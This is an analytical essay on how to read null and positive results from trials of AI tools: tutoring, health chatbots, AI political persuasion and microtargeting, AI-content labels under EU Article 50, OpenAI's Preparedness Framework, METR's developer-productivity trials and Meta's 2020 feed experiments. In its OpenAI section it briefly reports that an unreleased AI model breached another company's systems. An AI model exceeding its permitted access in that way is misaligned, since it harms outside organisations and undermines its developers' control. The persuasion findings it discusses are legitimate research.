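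A trial of an AI tutor could use human tutoring as its positive control. Oreopoulos and Low put the average effect of human tutoring at about 0.3 standard deviations, so a trial that fails to detect an effect from human tutoring has a problem with its pupils, its test or its sample size. Detecting the tutoring effect doesn't prove that the trial is sensitive enough, because it can still miss an effect of 0.1. In the laboratory trial of novices, a third group with a human instructor would have shown whether good help could make a difference within eight weeks.

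A cheaper safeguard is a manipulation check, which measures whether participants received the treatment as intended, for example through usage logs or by asking readers whether they noticed a label. The Tennessee programme passes this check for practice but fails it for conversation with the tutor. The Maryland trial fails it altogether. Researchers should decide in advance how much use would count as a fair test, because otherwise a tool's supporters can blame any null on low use.

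### Health chatbots, and what a buyer needs to know

A 2026 trial of a health chatbot for women during pregnancy and after birth also found no detectable benefit. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, notes that about one in eight women have depressive symptoms in this period. If a trial enrols women regardless of their symptoms, most of them have little depression to relieve. A chatbot that lowered symptoms by 0.4 standard deviations in the eighth who had them, and did nothing for the rest, would have an average effect of 0.05. If only half the women used it, the effect would be 0.025, and researchers would need about 25,000 women per group to detect it reliably. The same null result would be strong evidence against the chatbot if every participant had symptoms and most used it regularly. A health agency cannot tell which of these situations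 applies from a headline reporting "no benefit".

In another 2026 trial, a chatbot about the HPV vaccine did no better than written material. This kind of null is ambiguous because the result would be the same whether both sources were equally good or equally useless. A third group that received neither could distinguish between these explanations. An agency that already prints leaflets may not need that comparison. If the trial was precise enough to rule out a worthwhile advantage for the chatbot, the agency has little reason to pay for one.

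School systems and health agencies mainly need to know whether offering the tool works, because buying access does not ensure that people will use it. A precise intention-to-treat null is therefore a good reason not to buy, even if the tool helps the few people who use it. But the null applies only to the kind of offer tested. For example, a null from a trial that only provided logins does not show whether lessons planned around the tool would work.

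To decide whether better delivery is worth paying for, the district also needs to know how much the tool helps people who use it properly. If even they gain nothing, more training and supervision will not help. If they gain a lot, delivery may be the best thing to spend money on. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal tested stronger support for using Khan Academy in 83 Indian schools that all had access to it, and found that the support raised learning.

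A regulator worried about misuse most needs to know a chatbot's effect on the people who actually use it. Someone planning an attack will work much harder with the chatbot than a volunteer who opens it once. An average that includes many such volunteers could be close to zero even if the chatbot substantially helps a determined user.

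## Null compared with what: AI persuasion, political targeting and labels

The HPV vaccine chatbot trial was hard to interpret because researchers compared the chatbot only with written material. Research on political persuasion has the same problem, with more at stake. Researchers can compare an AI-written message with no message, with one written by a person, or with another AI message that uses no personal data about the reader. A null result in one comparison doesn't answer the others, but people arguing about regulation often cite it as if it did. They turn "AI is no more persuasive than a human campaigner" into "AI doesn't persuade people", even though campaigns employ human campaigners because they persuade people.

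### One set of messages, three comparisons

Microtargeting means tailoring a political message to what the sender knows about the recipient. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested how well GPT-4 could do this in an experiment with 8,587 Americans. Most participants read a 200-word message that GPT-4 had tailored to them using one to nine facts about them, such as their age, religion or party. Others read a generic GPT-4 message or one tailored to the wrong attributes. A control group read no message. Each message argued for a position on digital privacy, sanctions on China, NATO or renewable energy.

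On average, the targeted messages raised support by 4.83 percentage points compared with no message. They raised it by 1.71 points more than messages tailored to the wrong attributes (p = 0.15) and 1.37 points less than the generic message (p = 0.23). So the same messages look effective, slightly helpful or slightly counterproductive, depending on the comparison. The comparison with no message shows whether AI can move opinion, and the comparison with the generic message shows whether personal data made it more persuasive. The generic message raised support by 6.20 points, so AI messages can change minds even if targeting adds nothing.

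The p-value for the comparison with the generic message implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points. Even at the top of that range, personal data would have made the message only about a seventh more persuasive, so the null is fairly informative about the average effect. But the results varied widely by issue. The targeted messages did 4.65 points worse than the generic one on China and 1.65 points better on digital privacy. The interval for digital privacy is about −0.7 to +4.0, so a useful gain on that issue remains possible.

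In a University of Oxford (2024) announcement, Margetts said that the research went some way towards challenging the "grand claims" of technology leaders about microtargeting with models like GPT. It did so only for GPT-4 as it was in July 2023, using one style of prompt and a single written message. When Teeny and Matz warned against treating the result as conclusive, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They pointed out that they had never concluded personalisation was ineffective, and said they expected later experiments to find an advantage.

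### What personal data adds

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported that ChatGPT messages were more influential when they matched the reader's psychological profile. Their seven sub-studies had 1,788 participants in total, an average of about 255 each. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

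*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provided the most widely quoted evidence for personalisation. In the study, 900 people debated a social or political question online for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, politics and similar details. Compared with a human opponent who had no such details, GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81% (95% interval 26% to 161%). Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22% (−16% to +77%).

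The fact that the first result is significant and the second is not doesn't show that personal data made the difference. Showing that requires a direct comparison of the two versions of GPT-4. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives odds about 49% higher with personal data, but each version took part in only 150 debates, and the interval runs from −3% to +128%. The original article reported this difference as significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, changed the p-value to 0.07 after finding a calculation error, and advised caution in crediting personalisation for GPT-4's advantage. The correction moved the p-value above the conventional 0.05 threshold but didn't change the evidence much. The debates don't prove that personalisation fails either, because the data are also consistent with a doubling of the odds.

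An AI's lead over human opponents in the debates also does not show how far the AI moved people from their original views. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move further towards the side they had been told to argue, and away from their opponent's. An AI can therefore beat a human who is pushing people away from the human's own side.

A much larger study largely settled the question about personal data. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and others had also learned from data on demographics and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, with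 an interval of 0.22 to 0.64. The most capable models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points compared with no persuasive conversation.

Personalisation therefore has a real but small effect. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes it as "ineffective" in a study of 77,000 people, apparently this one, even though the interval excludes zero. The estimate of 0.43 points is also consistent with the earlier null result from Hackenburg and Margetts, who had only about a 7% chance of detecting an advantage of that size and whose interval comfortably includes it.

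The comparison may understate how much knowing about the reader helps a model persuade. People reveal their views and objections during a conversation, so even a model without a prior profile can respond to them. The experiments measured the additional effect of giving the model information in advance.

In these experiments, a ban on giving chatbots personal data for political persuasion would have reduced an effect of roughly ten points by about half a point. The ban might still be worthwhile for privacy. The experiments tested only the wording of messages, but campaigns also use personal data to decide whom to contact, which is another form of targeting. A null result for tailored wording is therefore not evidence that finding undecided voters in a marginal seat is useless.

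### AI against human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports the best-known null result comparing AI and human persuaders. It pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. This interval excludes an average advantage of 0.1 standard deviations or more for either side.

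However, the average may describe few actual situations, because results varied between studies much more than chance would explain. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true difference could range from about −0.2 to +0.25, depending on the setting. Five of the 12 estimates were for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. Hölbling and colleagues concluded that AI can match human persuaders but that its success depends heavily on how people use it.

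Even if an AI message persuades exactly as well as one by a human propagandist, the result matters to a regulator, because a group that could afford ten writers can now produce as much persuasive text as it likes. The relevant change is in cost and quantity, which a comparison of one message with another holds constant.

Earlier AI models tied with humans at persuasion, but newer ones have outperformed them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public. It also beat 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save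 the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave an average of 14.7 pence more than those who talked to professional fundraisers.

The researchers also deliberately produced a tie by limiting the AI to messages of about 50 words and making it wait about 90 seconds before replying, to match the debaters. They also coached 43 of the debaters on the AI that had beaten them. The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. The researchers imposed the limits to find out why the unrestricted AI wins, and few people would deploy an AI with them. The null is still informative, and a lobbyist could quote it accurately as evidence that AI is no more persuasive than a trained debater. The unrestricted AI wrote almost 300 words at a time and made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed.

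The table lists some of these comparisons. The last column shows how far the other side of each comparison moved opinion by itself, compared with no message or with a conversation that did not try to persuade.

| AI persuader | Compared with | Difference (points) | 95% interval | Effect of the other side alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 message with personal data | GPT-4 message without it | −1.4 | −3.6 to +0.8 | 6.2 |
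| AI conversation with personal data | AI conversation without it | +0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | About 9 to 12 for the most capable models |
| AI in conversation | Members of the public | +8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 | 4.7 |
| AI in conversation | Elite debaters | +4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 | 8.3 |
| AI slowed to human speed | Coached debaters | 0.0 | −1.7 to +1.6 | 9.7 |

The slowed AI moved people's opinions by nearly 10 points, about as far as the debaters did, so a difference near zero in the third column does not mean that opinions stayed the same.

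Whether a study finds an effect also depends on when the effect is measured. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4 (interval −1.1 to +1.9). The human effect was "no longer detectable", a null finding about the same conversations that had produced a large effect on the day. The first measurement is the relevant one for a referendum held the next morning, and the later one for lasting changes in public opinion.

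### Labels that readers believed

A null result about a remedy needs the same care. Many proposals would require publishers to label AI-generated content, and Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether a label makes a message less persuasive. In July 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They chose issues on which few people have firm views, so that the messages would have room to change people's minds. They told participants that an "expert AI model" had written the message, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about its origin.

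Participants' support was 9.74 points higher on a 100-point scale after they read a message. Every group read one, so the rise is measured only against support before reading, and some of it could reflect people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The comparisons between labels are more reliable because the researchers assigned the labels at random.

The label passed its manipulation check: 94.6% of those told that an AI had written the message believed it, while 31% of those who saw no label guessed that an AI had written it. Yet the AI label changed the message's effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label, with an interval from −1.73 to +1.96. The data therefore rule out the label removing more than about a fifth of the message's effect. This null is informative for a legislator who hoped that labels would make AI messages much less persuasive.

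The null result is less informative for somebody who would be satisfied with a small reduction. The AI label lowered the effect by 1.04 points compared with the human label, and the interval includes reductions of up to 2.89 points. In the study's older group, the reduction was 3.13 points and statistically significant. Gallegos and colleagues sensibly argue that the comparison with no label is the right one for policy, because human-written text would normally carry no label under the proposed laws.

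Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) drew different policy conclusions in two versions of *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In the earlier version, they said that any effect they had missed would be too small for persuasion to be the main reason for authorship labels. The published version drops that sentence and says that small effects may matter across large populations, particularly in elections. The second position is better supported, because whether a reduction of 1.7 points is negligible depends on how many people read the message. The same applies to any margin for harm to a population.

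The label's wording also limits how far the result generalizes. "Expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" is a recommendation as well as a disclosure. If "AI" lowered trust and "expert" raised it, the two effects could have cancelled out. A plain "AI-generated" notice might have a larger effect, or a smaller one if people scrolling through a feed overlooked it.

### Why other labels do have effects

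Other experiments have found that AI labels matter, partly because they measured a different outcome. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But Gallegos and colleagues note that people's ratings of political messages do not necessarily match how much the messages change their views, so a reader may rate an argument lower because it is attributed to AI and still accept its conclusion.

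Labels on AI-generated images are a stronger exception. In the two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labeling a post that contained such an image reduced belief in the post's central claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, and both intervals excluded zero. Labels also made people slightly less willing to share the posts.

A likely reason for the contrast is that an image works as evidence. A photograph of a politician taking a bribe supports the accusation only if a camera recorded it, so learning that software made it removes that support. But the strength of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it. A null result for labelled arguments is therefore poor evidence about labelled deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video of things that did not happen.

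Claims that deepfakes are no worse than other misinformation also depend on the comparison being made. If a fabricated video of a politician fooled 45% of viewers and a false headline about the same event fooled 45% of readers, this null result would count against a rule that singles out video as uniquely deceptive. It would not show that deepfakes are harmless, because nearly half the viewers believed something false. Researchers would need a third group that saw neither item to measure how much the video misled people. Testing whether a label protects people would require showing the same video with and without one.

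Labels can also affect content that nobody is worried about. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers distrusted labelled headlines even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. It also cites earlier research which found that putting fact-checking labels on some false stories made unlabelled false stories seem more credible. An experiment that compares one labelled message with one unlabelled message cannot detect this spillover. If AI labels have the same effect, a labelling law that most publishers obey could make unlabelled AI content from those who ignore it seem more credible.

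Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements that matched the reader's personality. According to the paper's title, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, the warnings did not remove the whole advantage of targeting. They may still have reduced it, and a regulator choosing between a warning and nothing needs to know whether they did.

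### What the label null means for Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required labels on some AI content since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the duty covers deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest. Agence Europe reports that the text duty applies only where nobody has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it. Chatbot providers must also tell users they are dealing with an AI. The accompanying voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply and offers a set of icons.

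The Commission says that these rules "help people recognise when content has been generated or altered by AI", and so reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. The study by Gallegos and colleagues supports the first claim. A label raised the share of readers who thought an AI had written the message from 31% to almost 95%, though this was in a survey that put the information in front of them. Someone who cites the study as proof that labels fail is confusing whether readers know an AI wrote the message with whether they change their minds.

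The second aim is harder to assess because deception and persuasion differ. A reader who knows that an AI wrote an argument, considers it and agrees has been persuaded without being deceived about its source. The label has prevented that deception, even if the reader's opinion moved as far as it would have without a label. But if "manipulation" includes mass messaging designed to shift votes, the null result counts against relying on labels to stop it. An official who defends Article 50 as protection against the persuasive power of AI text would need better evidence than this study provides.

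The study also tested text that may fall outside the labelling duty. Gallegos and colleagues checked GPT-4o's messages and corrected the factual errors by hand, and a publisher that reviewed its articles in the same way might not have to label them. The duty applies to text that nobody checked, and readers who notice mistakes in that text may respond to the label differently.

The Commission's announcement gives the purpose of the rules without mentioning any experiment on labels. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, quotes the code's overarching objective, which covers the EU's internal market, trustworthy AI, and the protection of health and safety. None of these aims depends on labels making messages less convincing. The null result could still influence what governments do alongside labelling. Gallegos and colleagues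 suggested media literacy education and limits on how widely platforms spread AI content.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for before it releases a model. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. Hackenburg and Margetts had already published their null result on microtargeting, so a reader might suppose that weak experimental results led OpenAI to drop the category.

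The section on persuasion in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cites no persuasion experiment, null or otherwise. It excludes persuasion on the grounds that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion does not fit the criteria for inclusion. A distorted election might not meet those criteria, because the framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

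OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators rather than as a core risk.

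One of OpenAI's proposed solutions does depend on evidence about labels. The framework cites the company's work on technical standards for content provenance, which record where a piece of media came from, and its support for state laws on the subject. Provenance information may well help with fabricated images, since labels reduce belief in them. The results for written arguments give less reason to expect it to protect people from a persuasive chatbot that says it is an AI.

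Experiments could inform the decision, because OpenAI's criteria imply particular comparisons. A tracked risk must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Comparing AI with human persuaders helps to assess this, and the 2026 results make it easier to argue that persuasion qualifies. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, so it matters that the effect fades over several months. No experiment on opinions can show thousands of deaths, so persuasion could fail the severity test however large its measured effect. OpenAI told Axios in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models breached another company's systems (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). If the new version keeps the same definition of severe harm, a stronger persuasion result would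 not by itself bring the category back.

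## External validity: other people, later models and whole societies

Early language models only matched human persuaders, but by 2026 newer ones were beating champion debaters. Studies of the early models could be right about those models and still be a poor guide to later ones. External validity is how far a finding holds for other people, settings, outcomes, AI models and times. A null finding can lack it even if the study was large, the participants used the tool and the control group did not.

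### How a new case can differ from the study

Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, separate four things that can change between a study and the case someone wants to apply it to: the people, the treatment, the outcome and the context. Suppose the very large scam experiment, which ruled out a 3-point rise, tested emails from one chatbot on American adults and counted how many people thought they were genuine. A regulator might be more worried about things the experiment didn't study, such as pensioners, phone calls in a cloned voice, the amount of money lost, or a country where banks contact customers by text message.

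A difference between the sample and the population matters only if it changes the effect. Suppose AI-written emails fool 6 percentage points more people over 65 than hand-written emails do, but make no difference for younger people. If 5% of the sample is over 65, the average increase is 0.3 points. In a population where 20% are over 65, it is 1.2 points, and for a scammer who writes only to people over 65, it is 6. Even if the researchers measured the 0.3 points perfectly, a regulator relying on that average would overlook a serious harm.

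Egami and Hartman also distinguish between predicting the size of an effect in a new case and predicting only its direction, which is easier. A drug that helps in one country, for example, will often help in another, even if it helps less. A null finding gives no direction to predict, so anyone who applies it elsewhere has to make the harder argument about size, that the effect will stay too small to matter.

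Munger (2023) argues in *Temporal Validity as Meta-Science* that findings may also fail to hold over time. Social media platforms and their users change so quickly that a finding may be out of date before researchers publish it. AI products change at least as fast. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore advises researchers to specify the population, task, organisation and AI system to which their findings apply, and what further evidence would be needed to apply them more widely.

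### What practitioners report about AI

The 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described several ways in which AI makes external validity harder to establish. One is that the model can change during the study. An interviewee who was planning a cybersecurity experiment noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an unannounced update. If every participant gets an update on the same day, the comparison between groups remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If only some participants get it, the researchers no longer know what treatment they tested.

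Users' skills change too. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning. To decide whether a model is safe to release, a developer needs to know what people will be able to do with it after years of practice, but an experiment measures what they can do now. Another interviewee complained that people often confuse the two.

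Researchers studying misuse also have to pick one route to the harm, because they can't test them all. A finding of no uplift in writing malicious code, for example, is not evidence about whether AI helps people choose victims or launder the proceeds.

One interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the point of comparison moves a little at a time. Suppose each new model raises novices' success rate by 2 percentage points, and a developer tests each one against its predecessor in a trial that can reliably detect only rises of 10 points or more. Five releases in a row will probably produce null findings, even though the success rate has risen by 10 points in total. Comparing every model with a fixed reference point would avoid this.

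### The METR trial of software developers

The trial with the most instructive history studied productivity at work rather than misuse. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 16 developers by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The developers worked on large, mature software projects whose code is public, and had an average of five years' experience on their project. METR paid them $150 an hour.

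Each developer listed real jobs they needed to do, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each job, the researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. They allowed it for 136 jobs and disallowed it for 110, and the jobs took about two hours on average. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

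The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but jobs took 19% longer when they could use it (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). After the experiment, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

The interval excludes zero, so this was not a null finding. But people have used it like a null finding about benefits, to argue that AI coding tools do not work. Low use does not explain the result, since screen recordings showed developers using AI in about 84% of the tasks where they could.

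Becker and colleagues looked for other explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, and depended on unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The researchers stressed that AI might save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that later models might speed up even these developers.

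Rogelberg (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* that the trial's result contradicted "lofty promises" about AI, including a 15% boost to US GDP by 2035. A trial of two-hour tasks done with early-2025 tools cannot contradict a forecast about the whole economy ten years later. The article reported the researchers' caution about generalising, but it described the tools as brand new to the participants, although 93% had used language models before and 44% had used Cursor.

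Fortune first published the story in July 2025 and ran it again in January 2026, still describing the study as recent. By then METR had been running a follow-up for five months.

### The follow-up, and why METR distrusts it

In February 2026, METR (2026) reported results from ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who had completed more than 800 tasks with newer AI tools since August 2025.

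| Developers | Jobs done from | Change in time per job with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | February 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original 16 | August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new results are null findings, but a result that is not significantly different from zero can still be significantly different from last year's. The change among the returning developers is larger than chance would easily explain. A rough calculation that treats the first two estimates as independent gives p = 0.02, although the ten developers who came back may differ from the six who did not.

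Commentators misread the follow-up in opposite directions. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, corrects people who cited the follow-up as proof that AI made developers 18% more productive. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, says the estimate for the original group was "essentially unchanged". The two estimates are almost the same size, but the original was a slowdown and the follow-up a speed-up.

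METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some jobs because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any job that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten jobs of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true average saving is 15%. If the developer holds back those three jobs, the experiment will find no saving, however many such developers METR recruits. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. The lower pay of $50 an hour may have made the problem worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each job had taken.

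One of METR's responses was to give all participants the same task, so that they could not choose which jobs to submit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make an AI training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

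Everyone in the pilot had AI, so nobody had a reason to refuse to take part. But this means the pilot measures only how much one model adds over another, not how developers would do without AI. That may soon be impossible to measure for experienced users, because the people who would be most affected will not join a control group that has no AI.

Asking developers directly costs less than running a trial, but the first trial is a good reason not to rely on their answers. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. Value can rise less than speed because AI leads people to take on jobs that were not worth doing before. METR also checked seven respondents who had reported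 at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could view the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gain.

### How long a finding about a named model counts

The 2025 trial will remain good evidence about Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but within a year it had become weaker evidence about current tools. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, a blog post updated in October 2026, still leads with the trial, though it acknowledges that METR's later estimates could not establish the current effect.

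How long a null finding stays relevant depends on what caused it, so no fixed number of months will suit every finding. If the model was too weak to help, the finding is in doubt as soon as a clearly better model appears, and AI developers can test for improvement with cheap automated tests. If the cause was human behaviour, such as pupils ignoring a tutor, a better model may change little. The METR result had causes of both kinds. The AI was likely to become more reliable with the next model, but the programmers' deep knowledge of their own code will remain a factor for longer.

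When models are improving, null findings about harm go out of date faster than positive ones, because a stronger chatbot might help people do something dangerous even if a weaker one didn't. If the weaker one did help, the stronger one probably will too, unless its developer has added better safeguards.

Suppose a regulator was 50% confident that a chatbot has no important effect, and a null finding from a study with 80% power raised that confidence to 83%. The developer then releases a new version, and the regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that it has an effect even if the old one had none. If any effect of the old version would persist, the regulator should be 83% × 60% = 50% confident that the new one has no effect. The old study still helps, because without it the figure would be 30%. But quoting 83% for the new version would wrongly assume that the update changed nothing relevant.

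### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

For social media, it is harder to tell whether findings about individual users apply to a whole society. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a set of very large experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Users agreed to take part, and the researchers changed what some of them saw.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. About 23,400 people took part on Facebook and 21,400 on Instagram, from late September to late December. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts.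 Their political attitudes, including their feelings about the opposing party, did not change detectably.

In a companion experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. People saw less political news and knew less about the news, but there was again no significant effect on polarisation. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the vote, and the effects on polarisation were again close to zero.

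These nulls are precise. A simple experiment with 23,000 people in two equal groups has a minimum detectable effect of about 0.04 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the figure for a typical uplift study. When the first papers appeared in July 2023, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that they added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. That was a fair description of the results for the features tested over three months, but the papers are much weaker evidence on the question people usually want to settle, whether social media has made politics more hostile.

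Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a more specific objection in *Science*, which had published the chronological-feed study. After the election, Meta made emergency changes to its algorithm to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The control group had the ordinary ranked feed, so these changes reduced the misinformation they saw. Readers could therefore have concluded that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does, when temporary measures caused part of the difference. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists at least six changes to the feed algorithm between 21 November and 17 December 2020, all within the experiment's last five weeks.

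Guess and colleagues stood by their findings and replied that they had already warned that a different algorithm might produce different results. The emergency changes do not undermine the random assignment, so the comparison is valid for the feed that Facebook ran that autumn. But they make that feed unrepresentative of the one Facebook runs in a normal year. If the changes also made the feed less divisive, the experiment understated the usual algorithm's effect on polarisation, but the analysis of misinformation does not establish that they did.

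### Later experiments that found effects

Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have since found political effects with far fewer people. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and the extension moved them up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

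The difference in treatment is a better explanation than sample size for why the Meta experiments missed such an effect. If answers on that scale have a standard deviation of about 20 points, a 2-point shift is 0.1 standard deviations, which the Meta experiments were almost certainly large enough to detect. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these changes could have opposite effects on polarisation.

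*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that assigned almost 5,000 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed became more conservative on several questions, such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Those who moved the other way showed no comparable change. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the researchers switched the ranking off.

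| Experiment | Change to the feed | Participants | Length | Main political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological (Facebook, Instagram) | About 23,400 and 21,400 | Three months | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer like-minded posts (Facebook) | 23,377 | Three months | No measurable change in eight attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved up or down (X) | 1,256 | Ten days | Feelings about the other party moved about 2 points |
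| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on or off (X) | Almost 5,000 | Seven weeks | More conservative views when switched on, no comparable change when switched off |

The Meta researchers tested only the switch from a ranked feed to a chronological one, on people who had mostly used the ranked feed for years. The X result suggests that this kind of null result can occur even when the algorithm has changed people's views, if the change happened before the experiment and does not reverse within weeks. But it does not show that Facebook's algorithm had the same effect. X was a different platform with a different algorithm, and switching feeds in either direction did not significantly affect how people there felt about the other party.

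### One person's feed and everybody's feed

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a tiny share of users, so politicians, newspapers and friends kept posting for an audience that mostly had ranked feeds. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians may write angrier ones, and people with a chronological feed will read those too.

A simple model shows what this does to the estimate. Suppose a person's hostility to the other party depends on two things:

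hostility = baseline + *a* × (own feed is ranked) + *b* × (share of all users whose feeds are ranked)

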